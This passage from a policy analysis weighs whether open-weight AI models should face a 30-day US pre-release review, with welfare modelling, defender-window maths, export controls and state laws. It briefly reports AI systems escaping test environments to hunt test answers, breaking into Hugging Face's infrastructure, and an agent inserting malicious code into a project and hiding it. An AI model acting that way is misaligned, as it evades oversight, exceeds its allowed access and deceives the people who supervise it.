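This is a reason to review an open-weight model's refusals even though skilled people can remove them. But the 62% is an assumption, and it could be far too high if even one copy with the refusals removed appeared on a popular hosting site. The figure also depends on the model having refusals that work. The safety organisation SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on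 capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. However, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, so its safeguards might deter opportunists who state their purpose.

### Who wins the 2,048 cases

Commey compares four policies: controlled access through a hosted service, a defender-first window followed by public release, immediate release of the weights with default safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Commey scores each policy's welfare as its benefits minus its harms, and a score closer to zero is better here.

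| Policy | Welfare at the illustrative values | Share of 2,048 cases won |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

For the last column, Commey varied thirteen inputs, including the attackers' speed, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the harm from being unable to recall a model. He tested 2,048 combinations of values from across his chosen ranges and recorded which policy performed best in each.

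A 43.6% share means that release with safeguards won in 43.6% of the combinations, but it isn't a probability, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. The shares also change with the ranges. Controlled access won in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them, almost level with release with safeguards at 33.4%.

Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of cases where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% where it was in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3% with the slowest attackers to 12.9% with the fastest. So even in Commey's own cases, the speed of sophisticated attackers matters less than the number of amateurs a release would help and the damage they would do.

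The window that scored −1.067 lasts 1.72 years, far longer than any American review. Putting a 30-day window into the same equations gives −1.113, almost exactly the score for immediate release. Commey counts differences below 0.01 as near ties. At his illustrative values, then, a 30-day defender-first window makes hardly any difference for an open-weight model. That result includes the head start for selected defenders, so a review that gave nobody early access would score worse.

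### What 30 days can buy defenders

A defender-first window works only if the defenders finish their protection before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a yearly rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

*P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))*

The first part is the chance that defenders beat the attackers if the window never closes. The second part accounts for its closing date. Commey's illustrative μ is 2.5, which means that defenders take almost five months on average, and λ is the attackers' 0.95. For 30 days, τ is 30/365, or 0.082:

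*P = 2.5 / 3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45 × 0.082)) ≈ 0.72 × 0.25 ≈ 18%*

| Window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| 14 days, which some in the industry wanted | 9% |
| 30 days, the maximum in the executive order | 18% |
| 90 days, the maximum in the abandoned draft | 42% |
| Five months | 55% |
| No closing date | 72% |

For a 30-day window, how fast attackers find a substitute hardly matters. Even if they never found one, the chance would rise only from 18% to 19%. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise it to about a third. Officials would therefore get more from the 30 days by helping defenders install fixes quickly than by worrying about the attackers' other options.

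The formula describes one representative deployment. It leaves out the benefit that defenders who finish on day 31 still get from starting early, as well as leaks from the selected defenders and fixes that don't work. The 18% is therefore useful for seeing which quantities matter, but too rough to use as a forecast.

### Why the measured lag is not the attackers' rate

λ is the rate at which a particular group gets something good enough for a particular job, by any route. The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured on hacking tasks doesn't measure this, because it is the time between the releases of two models. Treating the lag as a five-month average wait would make λ 2.4 a year and lower the chance of success in a five-month window from 55% to 44%.

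A group can get a capability sooner or later than the lag between closed and open-weight models suggests. A spy agency that steals a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open one. A small criminal group or a small hospital may wait longer than the lag because it lacks the hardware. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. An open-weight model can also match a closed one at finding flaws but still be unable to carry out a whole attack.

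Commey says the available evidence doesn't determine λ for attackers or defenders. To estimate it, researchers would need records of when each group got adequate substitutes, and those records would be hard to collect from attackers.

The lag is more useful as an estimate of τ, the time before anyone can download a model with a given ability. AISI similarly treats the lag as time to prepare, and in July called it a "short window".

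Delaying a model for review therefore helps less when it trails a closed model. Suppose selected defenders have used a closed model for five months when an open-weight model of equal ability is ready. Holding the open-weight model back for another 30 days raises the defenders' chance of having finished from 55% to about 60%, though the unrounded gain is closer to four percentage points than five. The full 18% applies only to an open-weight model whose abilities are new to everyone.

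Defenders who can't use the closed model get little from those extra 30 days and lose a month with the open one. So AISI and Commey don't really contradict each other, because AISI describes defenders with access and Commey is mainly worried about those without it.

### Early access under Project Glasswing

Anthropic has run the best-documented defender-first window so far. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

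Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and, by May 22, had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

Many of the 530 reports were recent, and the usual deadline for fixing a flaw before publishing it is 90 days. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. If all defensive work went that fast, the formula would give a 30-day window an 86% chance of success. But an average taken while most flaws are still open may leave out the ones slowest to patch, and users still have to install each patch. Companies fixing their own code were much quicker, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available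 Claude model.

Project Glasswing is also limited by how few organisations it covers. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The project's roughly 200 partners are at most one in a thousand of those. That share understates the protection, because one partner's fix can reach everyone who uses its software, and Anthropic estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

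Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Glasswing began, and the model scored only slightly below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. So the partners had about five months before anyone could download a model nearly as good at this task. They used the time well, but their results from the first six weeks suggest that 30 days is enough to find a great many flaws but not to fix most of them.

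When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, it also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, according to Axios. Maintainers without powerful computers could use that offer to defend their projects, whereas downloading the weights would help them little.

### Hugging Face's blocked requests

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. It took credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions and work out what the intruder had touched.

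The responders first sent the records, which contained real attack commands, to closed models through commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests. The responders then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

The attack came from OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to their tests, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). They included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to the unreleased one. *When guardrails go wrong*, an open letter, argues that this reverses the usual view that open models are dangerous and closed ones are safe, because closed models made the attack and then failed to help the defence.

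The dates give the exemption's supporters an even better argument. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. A 30-day review would have held it back until July 16, the day Hugging Face published its account. The responders would have had to use an older open-weight model, which might have done the job more slowly or missed something. (Z.ai would probably not have joined an American review, but an American developer in the same position might have.)

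However, the responders needed a capable model that would accept attack records and keep them private. Publishing the weights is only one way to provide that. Commey suggests that important organisations could keep an approved model on their own computers without the developer releasing it publicly. Hosted services could also offer an emergency mode to identified responders. Anthropic already lets verified security professionals use its models without certain safeguards, though that doesn't keep the records in-house.

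Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a model ready before an incident. SANS, which trains security professionals, gives the same advice. A defender who follows it will already have an earlier model installed, so would lose less from a 30-day delay to the next one.

### Who adapts faster

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. The Next Web reports his argument that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital takes longer to adapt.

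In Commey's terms, Papadatos describes the delay between getting a model and using it effectively. Commey tested this by giving attackers and defenders the weights at the same time and varying how long each took to use them. Immediate release beat a defender-first window only when defenders were faster. If Papadatos is right about hospitals, they won't benefit much from getting the weights on the same day as a ransomware crew.

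But hospitals don't write most of the software they run. A browser maker can fix a flaw once and send the update to every hospital, which is closer to what Delangue describes. Kapoor and colleagues also expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in some ways, because defenders have better access to their own systems and can search huge numbers of records for signs of an attack. The defenders' advantage probably differs between a company that updates its software automatically and a clinic with old machines that staff are afraid to restart.

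Serious software flaws came to light so quickly in October that some security experts called the month "Black October" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #84*). The worst was in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Several groups found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, so reviewing open-weight models wouldn't have affected its discovery.

A head start shared among many defenders can end early, even when all of them mean well. The maintainers of PHP planned to distribute a fix for a flaw before announcing the flaw, but *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the secret came out more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who had learned that something was coming, said his team found the flaw independently the same night and later decided to ship fixed software ahead of schedule.

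Nathan Lambert had written a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by this but says he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" may understate a period of expensive and difficult repairs. He also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaws, for example, a criminal would have to get people to visit a malicious website.

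Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks open-weight models are the more urgent danger. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he expects criminals to use them to find unknown flaws and to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. Yet he too wants the debate to move beyond denying attackers access to the best models. Someone can share Saxe's fears and still doubt that holding back each open-weight model for a month is the best use of defenders' time.

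## Foreign releases and the incentive to publish weights

The US framework can delay a model only if the developer takes part. Chinese labs make the strongest open-weight models and were never likely to volunteer, so ending the exemption would in practice affect only American developers. It would also remove a possible incentive for them to publish weights, since publishing now exempts a model from review.

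### What an American-only review could prevent

A 30-day review would have delayed the release of Amazon's Ergo from December 1 to December 31, 2026. But an attacker could have used Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro during that month, since it scores higher and was already available to download.

Reviewing an American model that leads the field would achieve more, but only until somebody else catches up:

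*time gained = the delay, or the time until an unreviewed developer publishes a comparable model, whichever is shorter*

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks. Even if reviewers had persuaded OpenAI to cancel the release, they would have delayed the publication of a model this capable by only weeks.

This assumes that the foreign model is a good substitute, which a higher overall score doesn't guarantee. On October 15, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 816 gigabytes, which just fits. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1,400 gigabytes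 even at half a byte each. Someone who wants privacy but can't rent a rack of servers might therefore get more use out of the weaker American model. An American model could also be unusually good at one dangerous skill, such as biology, while being weaker overall.

Substitutes matter much less when the risk is an accident. A company that installs Ergo is exposed to Ergo's flaws whether or not Kimi exists, so a review that led Amazon to fix a flaw would help that company. But the framework's benchmark measures hacking ability, and reviewers might not look for other kinds of flaws.

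A review that covered only American developers would probably do little to reduce the risk of deliberate misuse in late 2026. It could reduce that risk much more if an American open-weight model took a clear lead.

### MacCarthy's case for coverage

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exemption confuses making a model acceptably safe with deciding whether to publish its weights. He argues that publishing the weights shouldn't excuse a company from making the model safe, because open and closed models go wrong in the same ways. UK AISI reported that an agent using Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then hide what it had done. Moonshot's open Kimi K3 also got out of its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

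This is more convincing for accidents than for deliberate misuse, where attackers may have a substitute.

Besides ending the exemption, MacCarthy wants Congress to make testing compulsory for open and closed models, and he accepts that this would require banning models that fail. His earlier article, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), proposed using the same compulsory tests to handle the risk from Chinese models.

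The usual reply is that nobody can enforce such a ban. MacCarthy quotes Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, as saying that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". Peng thinks a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the model.

MacCarthy answers that people raise the same objection to gun control, and that governments ban guns anyway, with good results. They also outlaw copyright infringement, although some people still infringe. He adds that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all these companies. A banned model would still circulate, but only in the kind of underground market where people buy stolen credit cards.

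Copyright is a better comparison than guns, because a manufacturer has to make each gun, whereas one surviving copy of a model can supply everybody. Piracy is still easy, yet plenty of people pay for films because the legal services are more convenient. A ban on hosting would probably work similarly, stopping ordinary businesses and deterring many opportunists but doing little to stop a state agency with its own servers.

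Peng's reply also overlooks that someone who has the files may still be unable to run them. A criminal who can't afford about $72 an hour for private servers has to use a hosting company, and a ban could close the American ones but leave those in other countries open.

A ban would also take the model away from defenders. Hugging Face's responders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the July break-in. If GLM-5.2 had failed a compulsory test in June, they would have had to work without it or break the law.

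Courts might also limit such a ban. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but he recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for them.

### Bargaining with China

MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach developers and servers abroad. He proposes negotiating, above all with China. The two countries already cooperate against child pornography networks and online scam centres, and he thinks they could also cooperate on AI risks if the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical". To gain leverage, the United States would make compliance with its safety rules a condition of access to the American market. He argues that the exemption gives up this leverage.

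Moonshot would have something to lose if its market access were threatened, even though it gives its model away. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that runs a hosting business and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Moonshot can charge large American hosts under such agreements, and would lose that income if they had to drop the model.

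Officials would need a compulsory rule to make this threat. If they extended the current voluntary framework to open models, Moonshot could ignore it and keep its American customers. MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because the government can threaten uncooperative companies with export controls, but that threat is much more serious for a company based in the United States.

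China and the United States have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). These steps are still far from an agreement to hold back a model. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, expects proposals about losing control of AI to gain little support in China. It says joint work against people who misuse AI for hacking, biology or chemistry may be more viable, and these are the risks that removable safeguards make worse.

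### Where export controls can work

The US government can also restrict exports, as it did in June when it barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

The order was crude, but it worked because Anthropic ran the service that every customer used. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the order would not have affected the copies people already had. Khawam concludes that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still help, but only if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

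The US government could require an export licence before an American developer uploads a model's weights. Since anyone in the world can download published weights, this would amount to requiring permission to publish at all. An earlier article in Just Security similarly objected that developers would have to check who their users were, which would defeat the purpose of open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered the weights of some closed models but excluded published ones, much as the current framework does.

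Officials can also apply controls to chips. These controls can make a Chinese lab's next model harder to build, though they can't stop it from publishing a finished one. They take longer to work, and labs can get around them. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, says Moonshot got hold of advanced chips both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand.

Hosting companies are another chokepoint, and people who disagree about export controls are closer to agreement here. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that the government abandon controls on open models, which it says don't achieve their aims. But it also argues that the companies providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse. MacCarthy would start with the same companies.

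### Testing Chinese models after release

The government doesn't need a Chinese lab's permission to test a model that anyone can download. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* uses this access as the basis for a policy in which the United States would test Chinese models quickly, publish the results, use them to set standards for all models, and then restrict the ones that fail.

In one article, a former US diplomat describes seeing CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Faster publication is possible, since the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model's launch. The article estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

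The standards would be voluntary at first. Hosting companies and large customers might adopt them, and the government could later write them into its contracts, as it did with its rules for protecting sensitive information. Hosts currently check little. Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight ones, and that it leaves evaluation to the customer.

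The article suggests imposing restrictions through a Commerce Department programme that covers foreign technology in American supply chains. The department used it in 2024 to ban products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and in 2025 to ban a whole category of Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars. The department could likewise bar American companies from hosting a particular lab's models, or any model with certain weaknesses.

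Dropping Chinese models from American hosts would protect the models' users more than the people attacked with them. Some of the article's evidence is about danger to users. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese models are also easier to hijack with instructions hidden in the material they read. An American company avoids both problems if its host drops the model, but a ransomware group that has already downloaded the model can keep using it.

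The article also warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) reports that in October the Department of Homeland Security ordered most civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's models and any technology developed using them, without specifying the security threats. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory but, in the same statement, asked Washington to make good use of the new AI dialogue. The ban on technology developed using the models may be hard to enforce, because an agency would have to know, for instance, whether a contractor's programmers had used DeepSeek to write some of their code.

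In 2025 the administration discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios. Liability would give hosts a strong reason to test models themselves. It might also lead them to drop Chinese models altogether, including ones that defenders find useful.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government could stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model's weights, which American reviewers can't do. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but the draft is lenient towards open models. The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces.

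Without the exception for public technology, the thresholds would cover the leading models. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, a model's core technology is restricted if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. ERNIE is closed, so it doesn't qualify for the exception. The open versions of the other two do, and so does DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten.

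China and the United States have therefore both made it easier to publish a powerful model than to keep control of it, at least in this respect. The important uncertainty is how Beijing would treat a model that isn't public yet. If a lab needed even a simplified licence before uploading new weights, officials could refuse it. The draft also prohibits exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restricts exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI, so officials might have grounds to refuse a licence for a model that was very good at hacking.

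So far Beijing seems to want the releases to continue. Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in July, despite speculation that safety worries would end it. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, thinks he sees a rare chance to get other countries to build on Chinese technology while cheap, open American alternatives are scarce. But officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed, since June. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the best future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Asia Society thinks Chinese labs may be wrong to assume that support for open weights will last.

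If China did keep its best models from being released abroad, the American exemption would matter far more. The best downloadable model might then be American, and attackers would have no equally good foreign model to use while it was under review.

### When it pays to publish weights to avoid a review

A company that publishes weights to avoid a review saves up to 30 days but gives up control of its model for good. If a better model will replace it after T months, a month's wait costs about 1/T of its income. Publishing loses some share, s, because other companies can then host the model too. Avoiding the review pays only if:

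*s < 1/T*

If T is four months, publishing the weights is worthwhile only if the company loses less than a quarter of its income by doing so. If T is a year, the limit is about 8%. A leading company that sells access to its model would probably lose much more than that, because competing hosts would push the price down.

A company that makes its money from other products, such as Nvidia with its chips, can meet the condition more easily, but it often has good reasons to publish anyway. The exemption is more likely to sway an undecided company with few paying customers and a model that will soon be out of date. A restrictive licence further lowers the cost of publishing, because the developer can charge large hosts and let everyone else use the model for free.

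The calculation leaves out what the developer expects the review to find. Publishing the weights saves a company only the month if it expects reviewers to find nothing. It has more to gain if it fears they will find something serious, which is also when reviewers most need to see the model.

### Meta's Muse Spark releases

Meta looks like the obvious example. It kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed, then announced that it would publish the weights of version 1.2 within days of learning that open models were exempt. But the dates don't fit the theory very well:

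| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 8 | Meta releases the first Muse Spark as a closed model |
| July 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 becomes available through a programming interface |
| August 4 | Officials brief companies on the exemption |
| August 5 | Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 as a service and discloses the security-test incident involving 1.1 |
| By August 10 | Meta promises to publish the weights of 1.2 |
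| October 15 | Meta publishes them as Muse Spark Open |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the day of the first release that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). He made the statement almost four months before the briefing and nearly two months before Trump signed the executive order.

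Publishing the weights in October also wouldn't have let Meta skip a wait in August, when customers were already using version 1.2, unless the framework exempts a closed model whose developer plans to open it later. Outsiders don't know whether it does. People briefed on the framework thought Meta might not have to take part anyway.

Meta had other motives. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes an essay in which Zuckerberg set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models closed. Meta was also trying to get more competitive models out of its huge spending on AI, and Zuckerberg was campaigning for looser US rules on training data and distillation, according to National CIO Review's *Meta Expands Its Open-Weight AI Push*.

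The exemption may be mostly a result of companies' support for open weights rather than a cause of it. MacCarthy traces it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association, which were worried about export controls on open models. Companies that already favoured open weights helped to get the exemption, so their later releases are poor evidence that it changed their minds.

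OpenAI and Anthropic both came under heavy government pressure in June, and neither responded by publishing the weights of the models concerned. This is a little evidence against the theory, but the exemption didn't exist yet and both companies had a lot of revenue to lose. Nobody has publicly identified a developer that published a model's weights to avoid review. The scheme is only four months old and its rules are secret, so a few such decisions could easily have gone unnoticed.

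Meta reviewed Muse Spark Open itself before releasing it. It gave the model extra safety training, tested it against its own framework for the most severe risks, and said the model met the thresholds for release. It published a summary of the results with the weights and promised the full evaluation report "soon", so outsiders couldn't check the details before the model was public. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for training the model further. These tools help businesses adapt the model, but they would also help someone undo the safety training.

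### Whether review would send users to Chinese models

Supporters of American open models worry that reviewing them would help China. Most governments, universities and startups can't build a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend on an expensive closed one, so they will build on whatever open models exist. Shutting down American open-weight development would push them towards Chinese models, as another article in Just Security argues. That switch could raise risk, even if every American release became safer, if Chinese models are more likely to help with scams and easier to hijack.

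This is a good argument against a ban, but a review lasts up to 30 days. In July, before anyone knew about the exemption, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese. Customers who choose on price and performance had mostly made their choice, and review had not caused it. Customers who insist on an American model wouldn't necessarily switch to a Chinese one. If a review had delayed Ergo in December, they could have used Muse Spark Open, which had been out since October. Federal agencies couldn't have switched to DeepSeek.

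The users who might switch are those starting a project that month with no strong preference about a model's origin. Some would stay with the Chinese model afterwards, because moving a finished product to a different model takes work. The effect would be much larger if the prospect of review stopped American companies from publishing weights at all. But the officials who want to extend the framework expect government approval to make open models more attractive to businesses.

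Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, made the opposite prediction about the exemption. He told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost", which he thought was probably not what the administration wanted. Closed American competitors may have to wait a month, but the Chinese companies don't have to, and they still wouldn't if the exemption ended.

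A developer can also schedule a review so that it doesn't delay the release. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 as a service for 71 days before it published the weights. If the open version was ready by mid-September, reviewers could have tested it for 30 of those days without holding up publication.

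## Other ways to decide which models are reviewed

The exemption sorts models by how their developers release them, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Özcan and colleagues point out that in July 2025 the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were all open-weight, but some were about 400 times larger than others. A rule could instead sort models by what they can do, by how much computing was used to train them, or by how they compare with models people can already download.

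### The 2024 plan to watch closed models

In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence either to restrict open-weight models or to rule out restricting them later. It advised the government to keep watching and, above all, to test the best closed models, because their abilities were a good sign of what open models would later be able to do. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between closed models gaining an ability and open models matching it.

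For each risk, officials were to choose warning signs, a threshold for each, and possible responses if a sign crossed its threshold. They would have to act before an open-weight model had the ability that created the risk, because it might be impossible to remove afterwards. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models to test before their developers published the weights, but a blanket exemption would prevent officials from using them.

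Open-weight models often trailed closed ones by longer in 2024. Özcan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from that year of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. On hacking, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026. Legislation can take longer than that. California's legislators introduced SB 53, their AI safety law, on January 7, 2025, and it became law almost nine months later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. If officials wait for a closed model to show a dangerous ability before they start writing a law, open-weight models will probably have that ability before the law takes effect.

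The White House took only two months to turn its executive order into a framework. Adding a 30-day test would bring the total to three months, which is within the four months of warning that closed models give. That warning is therefore still useful, provided that officials have already decided how they will respond to it.

### A hacking threshold for every model

The simplest replacement for the exemption is to keep the framework's hacking benchmark and apply it to open models as well as closed ones. Any model above the threshold would get the 30-day review, as in the officials' plan to include frontier-level open models. Third Way, a think tank, wants review to be compulsory for models above set levels of training and ability, with further evaluations after release.

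Selecting models for review by their capabilities would cover the models that matter most for hacking and leave small developers alone. But someone would have to test each model to find out whether it needs review, and developers publish far too many models to test them all. NTIA suggested first counting the calculations used in training to pick out models for a closer look. That takes little effort, but any fixed threshold goes out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, yet it had too few parameters to meet the government's definition of a potentially dangerous model.

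Testers also need enough staff to finish on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to make CAISI tests compulsory. Under the proposal, developers could go ahead with a release if CAISI missed its deadline, and CAISI couldn't block a release even if it met the deadline. The rule would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test models on time. A missed deadline would matter more for an open-weight model because its developer can't recall it once it's released.

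The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that people make thousands of variants of an open model, so a federal test could be obsolete within days and still leave a "misleading government-approved glow". This is a good reason not to certify open models as safe, but a weaker reason not to test them, since most variants probably keep the original's hacking ability.

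### Reviewing only models that beat the best download

Officials could review an open-weight model only if it is better at some dangerous skill than anything people can already download. This follows the marginal-risk argument closely, since a developer whose model gave attackers nothing new would be exempt from review.

Thinking Machines, an American developer, already judges its own releases partly in this way. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company assessed two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and retrained both models to comply with harmful requests. It found that neither model had more dangerous abilities than existing open-weight models. It called such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether the models' handling of images and sound, or the ease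 of customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use. A rule based only on test scores would not take these factors into account.

Whether a model is reviewed also depends on the choice of test. Kimi K3 clearly beat GLM-5.2 at hacking, so it would have triggered a review if Moonshot had taken part. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, might not have, because it scored below a DeepSeek model on Moonshot's own test of exploit writing after Moonshot filtered its training data. Yet K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. A developer that wanted to avoid review could weaken one measured skill until its model scored just below the threshold.

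The threshold for review would also rise with every release, including releases from labs whose models no American reviewer has tested. As long as Chinese labs publish the strongest open-weight models, their releases would in effect determine which American models the US government reviews.

### Size and revenue thresholds in three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $210 million.

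The definitions in California's SB 53 don't distinguish between open and closed models. The law defines "deploy" to include making a model available to others for copying or modification, so uploading the weights counts as deployment (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Some of a developer's duties depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents and, by the time it releases a model, publish a short report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

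California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York, unlike California, exempts academic research at accredited universities and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

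Illinois goes further and is the first state to require independent audits, which large developers must undergo every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for both the audits and the safety frameworks. Under the bill that the legislature passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditors check whether a developer has complied with its legal duties, but they don't have to test the model themselves.

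None of the three laws therefore creates a pre-release review. Officials do not test the model, and a developer can publish its report and its weights at the same time. The laws may still reduce risk, because a large company that has to publish a summary of its risk assessments has a reason to do them properly, and the laws forbid false statements about catastrophic risk.

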